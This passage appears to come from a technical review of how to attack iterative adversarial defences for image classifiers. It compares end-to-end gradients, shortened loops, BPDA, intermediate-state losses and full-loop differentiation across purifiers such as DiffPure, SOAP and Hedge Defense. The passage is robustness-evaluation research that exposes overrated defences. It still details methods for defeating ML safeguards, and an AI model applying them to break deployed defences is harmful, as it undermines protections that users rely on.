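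Comparing PGD with SPSA on the same target shows how poor the end-to-end gradient is. On an ordinary convolutional network that Huang and colleagues trained for comparison, PGD cut accuracy to 42.31% and SPSA only to 66.61%, a gap of 24 points. On the first pass of CNN-F, the gap was 19 to 26 points across the five settings. End to end, it was at most 4.3 points, and in one setting only 0.4. Backpropagating through the loop therefore gave an attacker very little advantage over probing it at random, which is strong evidence of gradient masking.

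The lowest figure for CNN-F, 48.90%, may therefore be well above its accuracy under the best attack. None of the attacks that Huang and colleagues ran combines the right target with a good gradient. The first-pass attack lacks the right target, and the end-to-end attack lacks a good gradient. The paper also reports the lowest average accuracy under any single attack. Counting an image as broken if any of the attacks fools the network on it could lower that figure but not raise it.

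Huang and colleagues trained CNN-F on adversarial examples made by running seven PGD steps against the first pass only. The first-pass attack still matched or beat end-to-end PGD on CIFAR-10, even though CNN-F had been trained against it, which supports attacking the shorter loop. But CNN-F never trained on images that target its later passes, so it may have weaknesses there that the end-to-end gradient was too poor to find. This explanation fits the end-to-end SPSA results, in which CNN-F was 15 points less robust than the ordinary network.

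The success of the first-pass attack depends on shared weights. Huang and colleagues found that CNN-F's accuracy was 66.19% on adversarial images transferred from the ordinary network, compared with 48.90% on images computed on its own first pass.

### Attackers without internal access

Huang and colleagues argue that an attacker who cannot see CNN-F's intermediate outputs can only attack end to end, so a user might prefer a model that does well against that attack. This is true of attackers who can only send images to the classifier and see its final scores. They could use SPSA but not end-to-end PGD, which needs the weights and the code to backpropagate through the unrolled loop. Anyone who has those can run a private copy and compute the output of the first pass, even if the deployed service hides it.

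End-to-end PGD accuracy is thus a poor guide for choosing a model in either situation, because an outsider cannot run the attack and an insider has a stronger one. With the averaged readout, the variant that Huang and colleagues trained with the largest weight on clean images had the highest accuracy of any setting against end-to-end PGD, 68.76%, and the lowest against first-pass PGD, 44.60%. A user choosing by end-to-end accuracy would therefore pick the model whose gradients most obscure its weaknesses.

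### Five steps of a twenty-step purifier

CNN-F runs so few iterations that shortening it saves little. Hedge Defense, the purifier mentioned earlier, has a longer loop. It attacks the image a second time, starting from a random point within 8/255 of the input and taking 20 PGD steps that raise the classifier's loss summed over all classes. Its designers reason that wrongly classified images have stronger gradients, so these steps easily overturn a wrong label but hardly disturb a correct one.

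Croce and colleagues attacked the defence through five purification steps, using APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. They ran 50 iterations for each of five target classes and averaged over four random starts of the defence, which makes 1,000 runs of the purifier per image. With five steps in each run, the attack needs about 12,000 passes through the classifier. Using twenty steps would raise that to about 42,000.

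On the most robust of three classifiers, the five-step attack lowered the full defence's accuracy to 61.1%, while an attack computed on the classifier alone, without the purifier, left it at 65.9%. On the other two classifiers, the five-step attack lowered accuracy by 5.9 and 8.3 points more than the classifier-only attack. Counting an image as broken if either attack succeeded lowered accuracy by at most another 0.6 points, so the classifier-only attack broke almost no images that the five-step attack missed.

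The purifier's step size partly explains why five steps are enough. Each step changes a pixel value by 4/255, and the permitted range is 16/255 wide, so four steps can move a value all the way across it. A five-step purifier can therefore reach any point that the 20-step one can, and the other 15 steps mostly refine the result.

This experiment supports only part of the argument for shorter loops. It compares $K = 5$ with $K = 0$, but Croce and colleagues report no attack with $K = 20$, which might have been stronger still. They also used BPDA, which bypasses the gradient through the purifier at any depth, so shortening the loop saved computation but could not have made the gradient cleaner. The defence's designers ran an attack equivalent to BPDA on the full defence and found it only slightly more effective, on one model. But they ignored the random start, so their result does not show how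 a good 20-step attack would compare.

### Skipping the loop altogether

The surrogate that needs the least compute is the static classifier underlying the defence, and it is sometimes good enough. The SODEF defence passes a classifier's features through a neural ordinary differential equation, a layer in which the features flow for a fixed time under a learned rule. It was designed to make slightly different inputs flow to the same stable point. Its reported robust accuracy was 57.76%, up from 53.69% for the same classifier without the layer.

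Croce and colleagues attacked only the static classifier, with 100 APGD iterations on each of several losses, and tried all the resulting images on SODEF. SODEF's accuracy fell to 52.2%, slightly below the 53.9% they measured for the static classifier on the same 1,000 images. With a larger classifier, SODEF's designers had reported 71.28% accuracy under their own attack on the whole defence. The same kind of transfer, which never used the differential equation, reduced it to 65.02%.

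That direct attack, however, had poor gradients. The designers had used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation backwards in time and is only as accurate as the numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead backpropagated through the solver's own steps and brought SODEF down to 49.28%. The test images may differ, so the three-point difference from the transfer result is only approximate. Still, it suggests that the static attack outperformed the direct one because the direct attack's gradient was bad, and that attacking the whole loop with a better gradient was more effective than either.

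### How AutoAttack makes transfer look weak

SODEF's designers had also tried transferring images from the static classifier, but with little success. They used AutoAttack, a popular package of four attacks. By default, it returns the original image if its attacks fail or the classifier already misclassifies the image. The static classifier resists attack on more than half of the images, so more than half of the "adversarial" images they transferred were unaltered photographs.

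Croce and colleagues found that SODEF had 60.9% accuracy on AutoAttack's default output but 52.2% on the highest-loss images from APGD. Using the default output also inflated the measured accuracy of Hedge Defense from 65.9% to 69.2%, and that of a third defence, which purifies images with the help of a contrastive network, from 63.9% to 67.0%.

A perturbation that fails on the surrogate can still succeed on the defence, because it usually brings the image close to the decision boundary and the loop may then push the image across. A successful perturbation may leave the image only just beyond the surrogate's boundary, since AutoAttack does not work to increase the confidence of a wrong answer once it has found one. A small correction by the loop can then restore the right label. An attacker who plans to transfer should therefore keep raising the loss after the first success and save the highest-loss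 image for every input. The same applies when the surrogate is a shortened loop.

### When the static classifier misleads

AID-Purifier shows that transfer from the static classifier can fail badly even with properly saved images. The defence changes the input in about ten steps so that a second network, trained to distinguish adversarial images from clean ones, is more likely to classify it as clean. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the defence's accuracy was 62.0% on images transferred from the static classifier. When Croce and colleagues ran APGD on the defence itself, using BPDA for the gradients, accuracy fell to 29.1%. With 1,000 iterations and ten restarts, it fell to 25.0%.

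The table compares this case with others from the same study. All figures are robust accuracies in percent. The limit is 8/255, except for SVHN (12/255) and closed-loop control (2/255). Closed-loop control is a defence that corrects a network's internal activations as they pass from layer to layer.

| Defence | Static classifier alone | Defence, transfer from static | Defence, attack that uses the loop |
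|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary | 63.7 | 63.7 | not needed |
| SODEF | 53.9 | 52.2 | 49.28 (Lee and Kim) |
| Hedge Defense | 63.0 | 65.9 | 61.1 |
| AID-Purifier, CIFAR-10 | 49.3 | 56.0 | 43.8 |
| AID-Purifier, CIFAR-100 | 23.3 | 32.3 | 18.2 |
| AID-Purifier, SVHN | 10.5 | 62.0 | 29.1 |
| Closed-loop control | 0.0 | 34.5 | 9.5 |

The comparison for closed-loop control is the fairest because Croce and colleagues used 20 PGD steps in both attacks. Using the defence's corrections in the gradient lowered accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and switching to APGD lowered it further to 5.6%.

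At the other extreme, the anti-adversary defence alters each image to make the classifier more confident in the label it already predicts, so it almost never changes the label. Almost any image that fools the static classifier therefore also fools the defence, and an attacker can ignore the loop.

Between these extremes, the result depends on how many of the static classifier's mistakes the loop corrects. Transfer was most misleading for AID-Purifier on SVHN and for closed-loop control, the two cases where the static classifier had almost no robustness. This is probably because such a classifier is fooled by perturbations that stop working after a small correction, and the attacker finds these first, as in the two-pixel example. A robust classifier is fooled by fewer perturbations of this kind, so those that do fool it are more likely to survive the loop's corrections.

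Under transferred attacks, Hedge Defense, AID-Purifier and closed-loop control were each more accurate than the static classifier alone. Attacks that used the loop lowered the accuracy of all three defences, by 5 to 33 points. An apparent gain over the static classifier under a transferred attack is therefore weak evidence that the loop adds robustness.

### Varying the attack depth separately

A direct test of the shorter-loop argument would keep the defence at its full depth and change only $K$. Very few experiments on feedback networks come close to this. Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024), in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?*, studied networks in which the image stays fixed while neighbouring layers adjust to each other until they settle. They ran PGD against the state after 10 to 70 iterations. Attacks on earlier states were weaker, and the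 curves for 60 and 70 iterations coincided.

The trend is evidence against the argument for very short loops, at least in a network that takes the image as input throughout and converges. The network has four layers that update together, so the image needs four iterations to influence the last one. In the most extreme case, a loop of fewer than four iterations, accuracy is 10%, which is chance for ten classes, and a surrogate would have no gradient. However, it is unclear from the paper whether Mansingh and colleagues tested every set of perturbed images at full depth. If they tested each set at the depth used to make it, the experiment compares networks of different depths and does not measure transfer.

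Mansingh and colleagues ran the experiment to check for gradient masking. They reasoned that if the gradient vanished near equilibrium, attacks would weaken as the network settled, but the attacks grew stronger. This check is limited, because a gradient can improve with depth and still be poor throughout. Their black-box results on CIFAR-100 add support. With a limit of 5/255, the query-based Square attack left the network with 36% accuracy, while AutoAttack, which includes gradient-based attacks, brought it down to 10%. Gradients gave these attackers a large advantage, which they did not give the attackers who backpropagated through CNN-F. There is less reason to shorten the loop when the full gradient is this useful.

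Predictive-coding networks, in which each layer is used to reconstruct the activity of the layer below, would suit this test. *Predify* (Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues, 2021) added such feedback to two pretrained ImageNet classifiers. With no feedback iterations, the networks are identical to the originals, so the surrogate with $K = 0$ is the original classifier. Targeted attacks succeeded less often at later iterations on average, with some reversals. But the paper did not vary the number of iterations attacked separately from the number the network ran, so the decline could mean either that later iterations resist attack or that the gradient gets worse as the loop gets longer. Transferring the images that fool the original classifier to each later iteration would help distinguish these explanations. Mansingh and colleagues also warn that tests of such networks have covered very few iterations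 and could mislead.

Evaluations from 2026 tend to run the whole defence forward. Liu and colleagues define their attacker as optimising against the complete pipeline, although their loop has only one iteration by default. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) describes a test-time counterattack similar to Hedge Defense. Its adaptive attack runs the full defence forward and substitutes a simpler function in the backward pass (BPDA), with up to 100 PGD steps. *PurSAMERE* also uses BPDA, with the identity as the substitute, for 20 or 200 steps. In one version it fixes the random seed so that the attacker knows what noise the purifier will add. These attacks avoid optimising against the wrong target, which can happen with a shortened loop, but their gradients are approximate. None of the three evaluations tests a range of attack depths against a fixed inference depth, so they cannot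 show whether a shorter loop with an exact gradient would have been stronger.

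## The case for attacking the intermediate states

An attacker who runs fewer iterations can't account for what the later ones do to the perturbation. The alternative is to run the defence at full depth and place losses on its intermediate states, as Yang and colleagues do for equilibrium models. The gradient of a loss on an early state passes through fewer iterations to reach the image, so it is less likely to vanish or explode. A purifier also repairs an image gradually, with each iteration building on the previous one's output. If every intermediate state already looks like the wrong class, the later iterations have no good state to recover to.

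### What a loss inside the loop does to the gradient

The first part of the argument needs a qualification, because adding up losses on all the states gives the attacker a usable gradient, but one that may come mostly from the early states. In a purifier with 50 iterations that each multiply the gradient by 0.9, the gradient from the tenth state's loss reaches the image at 35% of its original strength, and the gradient from the last state's loss at 0.5%. If the losses on all 50 states are weighted equally, the first ten states supply about two-thirds of the total gradient and the last state supplies less than 0.1%. The attack then succeeds only if spoiling the early states also spoils the last one.

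In the two-pixel purifier described earlier, each of the ten iterations halves the sum of the pixels and keeps their difference, and the best attack raises $p$ and lowers $q$. The exact gradient of the loss averaged over all ten states is about (1.4, −0.6), which has the right signs, although the gradient from the first state alone would raise both pixels. With only three iterations, the average gradient is (2.17, 0.17), so the attack raises both pixels, and the loss on the last state rises by half as much as it would if the attacker used that state alone. The gradients from the early states outweigh the last one in the shorter loop because the purifier has not yet removed the part of the perturbation that will disappear.

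### Averaging gradients over SOAP's images

The most dramatic result for this view comes from SOAP, a purifier that Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021) present in *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning*. They train a classifier on a second task that needs no labels, then use that task to repair images at test time. In the version that did best on CIFAR-10, the task is to give the same class scores to an image and to a flipped and cropped copy of it, and the auxiliary loss is the squared distance between the two sets of scores. Shi and colleagues reason that a perturbation that changes the classification will usually disrupt this agreement too, so restoring the agreement should restore the correct label.

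SOAP purifies an image by running PGD in reverse, taking five steps of 4/255 that lower the auxiliary loss while keeping the total change within a budget. The right budget depends on the size of the attacker's perturbation, which the defender does not know, so SOAP repeats the five steps for eleven budgets and keeps the image with the lowest auxiliary loss. Croce and colleagues count 110 forward and backward passes before the final classification, and SOAP runs 518 times slower than the classifier alone.

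Shi and colleagues attacked the classifier without the purifier and then purified the attacked images. On their smaller network, a single gradient step left 51.02% accuracy and 20 PGD steps left 51.42%. Without purification, the same 20 steps would have left 0.15%. An attack with 20 steps should beat an attack with one, so the similar accuracies after purification suggested that the attacks were missing something.

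Shi and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the auxiliary task. This attacker raised the classification loss while lowering the auxiliary loss, to leave the purifier little to correct. SOAP's accuracy rose as the attacker gave the auxiliary loss more weight, which they attribute to the extra term obscuring the classification gradient. However, this attacker evaluated the losses only on the input image, not on the images produced by the purifier's five steps.

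Croce and colleagues did follow it. At each step of their attack, they purified the current image and kept the series of images $z_1, \dots, z_N$ that the purifier produced on the way. BPDA with the identity would use the classifier's gradient at the last image only. They took it at the intermediate images as well and averaged:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla_z L(z)\,\Big|_{z = z_k(x)}.$$

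The sign of this average gave the direction of the update. After 1,000 iterations of APGD, SOAP's accuracy was 3.7%, compared with 0% for the classifier without the purifier.

The short-path argument does not apply here, because BPDA skips the purifier's derivatives and so no term in this average passes through any iterations. Averaging would change nothing in the two-pixel purifier, because its classifier is linear and has the gradient (5, 3) at every state. It can help against SOAP only because a real network's gradient varies between images. Croce and colleagues rely on the other part of the argument, explaining that the method steers all the intermediate images towards an error. This suits SOAP well because its intermediate images differ from the input by a few small steps, so the classifier can still classify them meaningfully, and an image partway through a large budget may resemble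 the final image from a smaller one.

The fall from 51.02% to 3.7% does not isolate the effect of averaging, because the attacks differ in other ways. The new attack took 1,000 steps instead of one, with an adaptive step size, and ran the purifier at every step, which the original attack ignored. More steps alone would probably not have caused the fall, since 20 steps against the bare classifier did no better than one. A difference in set-up does not explain it either, because Croce and colleagues got 54.5% when they reran the single-step transfer.

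That leaves running the purifier and averaging over its images. The same 1,000-iteration attack with the gradient from the last image only would separate their effects, but neither paper reports it. The closest comparison is closed-loop control, another defence built on a classifier with no robustness. Its accuracy fell by 25 points when Croce and colleagues used the gradient of the final forward pass, without extra steps or averaging. Much of the fall in SOAP's accuracy may have come from the same change. Croce and colleagues recommend intermediate images as one of several approximations to try when gradient attacks fail. Using them would be a natural further test for *PurSAMERE*, which reports 69.08% accuracy under 20 steps of BPDA.

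### A loss for noisy images

Diffusion purifiers are harder to attack in this way because their intermediate images are full of noise. DiffPure, the most-tested diffusion purifier, takes 100 denoising steps on CIFAR-10 in the settings Lee and Kim list. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) considered putting a classification loss on the intermediate images. They rejected the idea because the classifier was trained on clean images, so its gradients on noisy ones are of little use. An attacker could train a separate classifier for each noise level, but they judged that this would take too much computation with so many levels.

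Their solution needs no classifier. The defence passes through each noise level twice, once while adding noise and once while removing it. Let $x_t$ be the image at noise level $t$ on the way up and $x'_t$ the image at the same level on the way down. If purification is working well, the two should resemble each other. The deviated-reconstruction loss measures how far apart they are:

$$L_{dev} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\alpha(t)\; \mathbb{E}\, d(x_t, x'_t)\right].$$

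Here $d$ is a distance, $\alpha(t)$ is a weight, and the inner average is over repeated runs with fresh noise. Kang and colleagues sample noise levels evenly and weight them equally. The attacker raises this loss, which pushes the denoising path away from the noising path. Denoising runs from the highest noise level, $t = T$, down to $t = 0$. The states at large $t$ therefore come first and are the fewest steps from the input, but the two paths coincide at $T$ and have had little chance to separate in these early states.

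This loss contains no label. It rewards any bad reconstruction, including one that the classifier still gets right, so the attack also needs the ordinary classification loss on the final image:

$$L = L_{cls} + \lambda L_{dev}.$$

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the added term does not improve the gradient of $L_{cls}$, which still passes through the whole loop. They expect the term to help indirectly, because a badly reconstructed image is more likely to get the wrong label. If $\lambda$ is too small, the attack depends on the poor classification gradient, and if it is too large, the attack is no longer directed towards the decision boundary.

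### What the theorem shows

Kang and colleagues support the loss with a theorem about total variation distance, which is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two that never overlap. Let $q_t$ and $q'_t$ be the distributions of $x_t$ and $x'_t$ for an adversarial image. In simplified notation, the theorem for DiffPure's kind of diffusion model states that

$$D_{TV}(q_t, q'_t) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{E + C_1} + P + R.$$

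$E$ is the diffusion model's mean squared error in estimating the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. $P$ grows with the size of the perturbation, and $R$ is the reconstruction error on clean images. The proof assumes that the model is accurate on clean images and that the length of the true score never exceeds some number $M$. If the two paths differ greatly while $C_1$, $P$ and $R$ are small, $E$ must be large. Kang and colleagues conclude from this that raising the deviated-reconstruction loss makes the diffusion model's estimates inaccurate.

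The conclusion goes further than the inequality. The loss measures the distance between individual images, and two noisy images can be far apart even when they come from the same distribution. A large score error also doesn't imply a wrong label. The constant $C_1$ is a bigger problem because it is at least $8M^2$ times the total noise rate between $t$ and $T$. The proof treats a noised image as Gaussian noise around a fixed picture. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the score then has a typical length of at least $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, so $M^2$ is at least 3,072 and $8M^2$ is at least 24,576. With DiffPure's noise schedule, going even one step below $T$ adds about 0.002 to the total noise rate, which raises the first term on the right above 3. Total variation distance can't exceed 1, so the inequality holds at every step whatever the value of $E$. The theorem therefore motivates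 the loss but provides no guarantee for images of this size.

### Results against diffusion purifiers

Kang and colleagues ran 100 iterations of an APGD-style attack with $\lambda = 1$, averaging over 20 random runs at each iteration. They tested DiffPure and a purifier based on DDPM, a diffusion model that works in discrete steps. The baseline for DiffPure was its designers' own attack, which used the adjoint method described earlier for SODEF, and the baseline for the DDPM purifier was BPDA. The table gives robust accuracy in percent under $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

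| Defence and classifier | Limit | Baseline | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | 70.64 | 46.88 |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 8/255 | 71.29 | 45.31 |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 4/255 | 81.25 | 75.00 |
| DDPM purifier, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | 75.00 | 54.69 |
| DDPM purifier, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 8/255 | 74.22 | 59.38 |
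| DiffPure, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 40.93 | 28.13 |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 4/255 | 44.39 | 31.25 |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, DeiT-S | 4/255 | 43.18 | 32.81 |

Attacks that only query the defence did far worse. Against DiffPure with the smaller CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy was 83.37% under SPSA and 82.81% under the Square attack.

Images that Kang and colleagues computed against DiffPure with a ResNet-50 also worked when they replaced the classifier. With WideResNet-50-2, the defence's accuracy on these images was 37.28%, about six points higher than under the direct attack. For the baseline attack, the gap was eight points. The smaller gap would be expected if the perturbation partly misleads the purifier, which both defences share, though a stronger attack often transfers better anyway.

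In an ablation, Kang and colleagues compared losses spread evenly over all noise levels with the same number of losses packed into the first third or the last third of the steps. Spreading them out lowered accuracy the most. Their explanations conflict. When they introduce the loss, they say the gradient path is short at large $t$, but when they discuss the ablation, they say the gradient problem occurs at large $t$, perhaps because they count the steps from the other end. The order of computation supports the first account. Either way, the result agrees with the idea of corrupting the whole trajectory, but it does not show that the attack needs the loss at all, because the ablation only compares placements.

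Another ablation varied the number of purification steps. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, robust accuracy rose from 12.46% at 50 steps to 28.13% at 150, then fell to 26.83% at 200, while clean accuracy fell steadily from 71.88% to 65.62%. Kang and colleagues think short purifiers are weak because their gradients are easier to compute. Short purifiers also add less noise, which may leave more of the perturbation in place, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

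### How much of DiffAttack's success comes from the loss

DiffAttack differs from its baselines in more than the loss. It recomputes the loop in segments during the backward pass, so it can backpropagate through every step in nearly constant memory, whereas the baselines had only approximate gradients. It also keeps optimising images that the defence has misclassified once, since a randomised defence may classify them correctly on the next run.

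Kang and colleagues varied the weight of the loss but never set it to zero. Against DiffPure with the smaller classifier, accuracy was 54.69% with $\lambda = 0.1$, 46.88% with $\lambda = 1$ and 53.12% with $\lambda = 10$. These figures suggest that the loss helps the attack by several points at the right weight, but the sample may be too small to support that. The paper reports 512 test images and three random seeds, yet these three figures and all nine main results on DiffPure are exact multiples of 1/64, as one would expect from 64 images. On 64 images, the result with $\lambda = 1$ differs from the other two by only four or five images.

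Evidence from outside the paper suggests that the gradient explains most of the fall in accuracy. *ADBM* (2024) proposes a different diffusion purifier and re-evaluates DiffPure using PGD with the full gradient and EOT. It describes no loss on intermediate states. This attack lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 71.29% to 45.83%, compared with 45.31% for DiffAttack. The half-point difference would be fewer than three images in 512. The comparison isn't controlled, because the attacks may have differed in effort, but it shows that an attacker can get nearly all of the 26-point fall without the deviated-reconstruction loss. The result is also hard to reconcile with the test of weights. If accuracy is about 46% with no added loss, it is hard to see why giving that loss a small weight should make the attack nine points weaker and a larger weight should restore it.

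In theory, the extra loss may be unnecessary. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue in *DiffBreak* that ordinary gradient attacks on these defences already act more on the diffusion model than on the classifier, and shift the diffusion model's outputs towards an adversarial distribution. If so, a loss on the final label would corrupt the intermediate states without a separate loss term for them. Kassis et al. attribute the robustness found in earlier tests to inaccurate gradients and improper evaluation protocols.

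Some recent evaluations don't use a loss on the intermediate images. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on the web pages that AI agents see. Its attack passes exact gradients through every denoising step but places the loss only on the final decision. A longer run and a restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points on a sample of 20 pages. An evaluator with a limited budget might therefore gain more from extra iterations than from a loss on the intermediate images.

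### Votes in capsule networks

Capsule networks allow a cleaner comparison, because the same attack algorithm can target either the output of the loop or the values entering it. Their neurons are grouped into capsules, and each capsule outputs a vector. *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* (Gu, Wu and Tresp, 2021) attacks networks in which 1,024 lower capsules each cast a vote for every class. A routing loop then combines the votes for each class. Each iteration takes a weighted sum of these votes and raises the weight of those that agree with the sum. The length of the resulting vector gives the probability of the class.

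The usual attack computes the loss from the final vectors and differentiates through the routing. The vote attack leaves out the routing and computes the loss from a plain average of the votes for each class. Gu and colleagues expect the damage to the votes to reach the final vectors, because the routing gives more weight to wrong votes when most votes favour the wrong class.

With PGD on CIFAR-10, the usual attack left 17.3% accuracy and the vote attack left 4.83%. On SVHN, they left 34.82% and 8.11%. The vote attack was stronger with all six attack algorithms tested, and with PGD it took about 12% less time. Because the perturbation limits and algorithms were the same, these results are much better evidence that the choice of target matters than those from SOAP or DiffAttack. But they support the shorter-loop view equally well. If routing starts from equal weights, as it commonly does,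 its first pass computes the average that the vote attack targets, up to a constant factor, so the vote attack is almost an attack on a loop shortened to one iteration.

How the attacker combines the intermediate values matters just as much. Gu and colleagues also computed a separate loss for each vote and averaged the losses. This attack left 43.31% accuracy and was far weaker than attacking the output, because a few votes with very large losses dominated the gradient. The successful attack on SOAP averaged gradients in much the same way, but over a few similar images that the classifier could each label, whereas a single vote is only part of a decision.

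Averaging can also weaken an attack when the terms disagree. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that EOT can make attacks on diffusion purifiers ineffective because it averages gradients over all the random runs. Its own attack concentrates on the vulnerable runs instead. This finding concerns separate runs, but the states within one run could conflict in the same way, as they do in the three-iteration version of the two-pixel purifier.

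Adversarial training removed most of the vote attack's advantage. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on images from the usual attack kept 45.49% accuracy against that attack and 43.65% against the vote attack. Training on votes alone did not work well. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the routing adapting to get around the perturbation.

They suspect that routing obscures the gradient, and one of their transfer tests supports this. They computed PGD images on an ordinary ResNet-18, the design used for the capsule network's lower layers, and those images fooled the capsule network 97.53% of the time. PGD fools that ResNet on every image, so the capsule network's accuracy would be about 2.5%, lower than under the vote attack. An attacker could therefore do better by using a network without votes or routing than by attacking either one inside the capsule network. The vote attack probably succeeded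 because it avoided a bad gradient, and the votes themselves may have had no special value as a target.

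## The case for differentiating every iteration

An attacker with a good gradient through the whole loop has no reason to work around the loop, as the vote attack on capsule networks did. Du et al. and Kassis et al. argue that attackers of purifiers can usually get such a gradient. They say the attack should raise the loss of the deployed classifier itself, and that only the full-loop gradient accounts for everything the iterations do to a perturbation. Any substitute adds an error that the attacker can't measure without computing the full gradient.

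Past results support differentiating every iteration, because the substitutes have overestimated robustness. Attacks transferred from the static classifier made AID-Purifier look far more robust than it was, and the adjoint method did the same for SODEF. BPDA with the identity as the backward pass has produced some of the largest errors.

### Purifiers that BPDA overrated

Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP), which adds noise to an image and then makes ten small corrections, had a reported accuracy of 69.71% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The strongest attack its designers tried was PGD with BPDA and EOT. Croce and colleagues pointed out that the attack didn't need BPDA, because each correction is a forward pass through a network and ordinary backpropagation can handle ten of those. They ran ten steps of APGD through the real corrections, averaging over 200 random runs at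 each step, and accuracy fell to 33.7%. Their gradient left out the calculation that sets the size of each correction, but including it did not strengthen the attack.

Lee and Kim got almost the same result, 33.48%, with 200 PGD steps and 20 random runs per step. They measured 66.91% under BPDA. The two groups used different optimisers and budgets, yet their results were within a quarter of a point of each other, so the gradient probably explains most of the fall. The optimiser also mattered. When Lee and Kim used AutoAttack instead of PGD, ADP kept 59.53% accuracy. AutoAttack largely stops at the first misclassification, which may be due to chance when the defence is randomised. In an example that Du and colleagues plotted, the loss was much lower at the first misclassification than after further steps.

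DISCO is a purifier that re-estimates the colour of every pixel with a small network. Its accuracy was 47.18% under BPDA and 0% when Lee and Kim attacked it with its own gradients. DISCO has no long denoising loop, so the number of iterations can't explain why BPDA failed.

Du and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. They attacked the same 510 images with 100 PGD steps and 20 random runs per step and changed only the backward pass. The table gives robust accuracies in percent. For the last three rows, the defence averaged 50 purifications of each attacked image.

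| Defence | Iterations | BPDA | Defence's own gradient | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 10 or fewer | 66.91 | 33.48 | Lee and Kim |
| DISCO | No denoising loop | 47.18 | 0.00 | Lee and Kim |
| DiffPure | 100 | 86.08 | 41.76 | Du and colleagues |
| DDPM purifier | 100 | 76.47 | 35.48 | Du and colleagues |
| Energy-based purifier, retrained | 1,500 | 49.80 | 6.08 | Du and colleagues |

DiffPure's accuracy on unattacked images was about 93%, so BPDA hardly counted as an attack on it.

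### When a gradient through the final pass is enough

An attack that differentiated far less of the computation broke closed-loop control, a defence that adds a correction to each layer's output. The defence chooses the corrections by gradient descent, pulling the activations towards a lower-dimensional space fitted to training images, and then runs the network again with the corrections applied. Its designers argued that attacking the whole system was infeasible because the attacker would have to steer the corrections towards zero and the gradient of the optimisation was too hard to calculate.

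Croce and colleagues ran the defence to compute its corrections, treated these as constants, and differentiated only the final pass. This attack cut accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and to 5.6% with APGD.

Unlike ADP, closed-loop control takes the image as input to its final pass, so the gradient through that pass is part of the full gradient, evaluated at the activations the defence uses. The attacker omits only how the corrections respond to the image. ADP uses the image only as a starting point, so a gradient through the last correction alone never reaches it, and an attacker using BPDA has to assume that the purifier returns its input. This is a bad assumption for ADP, which adds noise with a standard deviation of about 64/255, eight times the attacker's limit.

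How far a purifier moves the image still doesn't reliably predict whether BPDA will work. SOAP makes modest changes, and BPDA with averaged gradients reduced its accuracy to 3.7%. DISCO also aims to return nearly the same picture, yet BPDA revealed none of its weakness. A purifier can leave an image looking the same while removing most of a small perturbation, as in the two-pixel example, and the attacker needs to know what happens to that perturbation.

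The result for closed-loop control also provides little evidence about how accurate the partial gradient was. The underlying classifier had no robustness even at 2/255, so a crude gradient may have been enough. An exact gradient could have removed at most 5.6 more points.

### An exact gradient that equals BPDA

The energy-based purifier exposes a limit of the full-gradient view. It cleans an image with 1,500 noisy steps of the form

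$$z_{k+1} = z_k - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(z_k) + \eta\, w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is random noise, $\eta$ sets the step size and $U$ is the energy, a network output that is low for natural-looking images. The state Jacobian of one step is

$$J_k = I - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2 U(z_k).$$

The published network uses leaky ReLU activations, which consist of two straight lines joined at a kink. Its energy is therefore piecewise linear, and the second derivative $\nabla^2 U$ is zero everywhere except at the kinks. This makes the Jacobian of each purification step the identity, so the full-loop gradient is exactly the one that BPDA uses. The purifier responds to a perturbation only when the perturbation pushes the image across a kink into a region with a different slope, and the derivative does not capture this response.

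Du and colleagues therefore trained a new version with smooth activations, and the 6.08% in the table is for that version. The original kept 53.5% accuracy under BPDA, and differentiating every iteration could not have lowered it. The original may well be just as weak, since the two models did about equally well under BPDA. An attacker could check by testing the original on adversarial images made for the smooth version, or by running the original forward and taking only the derivatives from the smooth version. Du and colleagues leave defences with non-smooth activations to future work.

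### Why an attack can steer the purifier

Supporters of diffusion purification had a theoretical reason to expect robustness. A diffusion model trained on natural images should turn any input into a natural image, and adversarial images are supposed to be unnatural. In an idealised purifier, the probability of returning an image $z$ for the input $x$ satisfies

$$p(z \mid x) \;\propto\; p(z)\,\exp\left(-\frac{a\,\lVert z-x\rVert^2}{2(1-a)}\right),$$

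where $p(z)$ is the density of natural images and $a$ depends on the amount of noise. An output with a very low natural density should almost never occur. Kassis and colleagues object that this assumes the network supplying the denoising directions is accurate on every input. It is a trained network with errors of its own, and an attacker can look for inputs that exploit them.

Their theorem concerns what a full-gradient attack does to the purifier. Let $e(z)$ be the probability that the classifier gives a wrong label to the purified image $z$, and let $Q(x)$ be the average of this over all the paths the purifier might take from $x$:

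$$Q(x) = \int e(z_N)\; p(z_0,\dots,z_N \mid x)\; dz_0 \cdots dz_N.$$

The function $e$ does not change during the attack. Changing $x$ only changes the probabilities of the paths, so raising $Q$ means making the purifier produce images that the classifier gets wrong. Kassis and colleagues then write the last state as a function of the image and the noise draws $w$, whose distribution does not depend on $x$. Under smoothness assumptions, this gives

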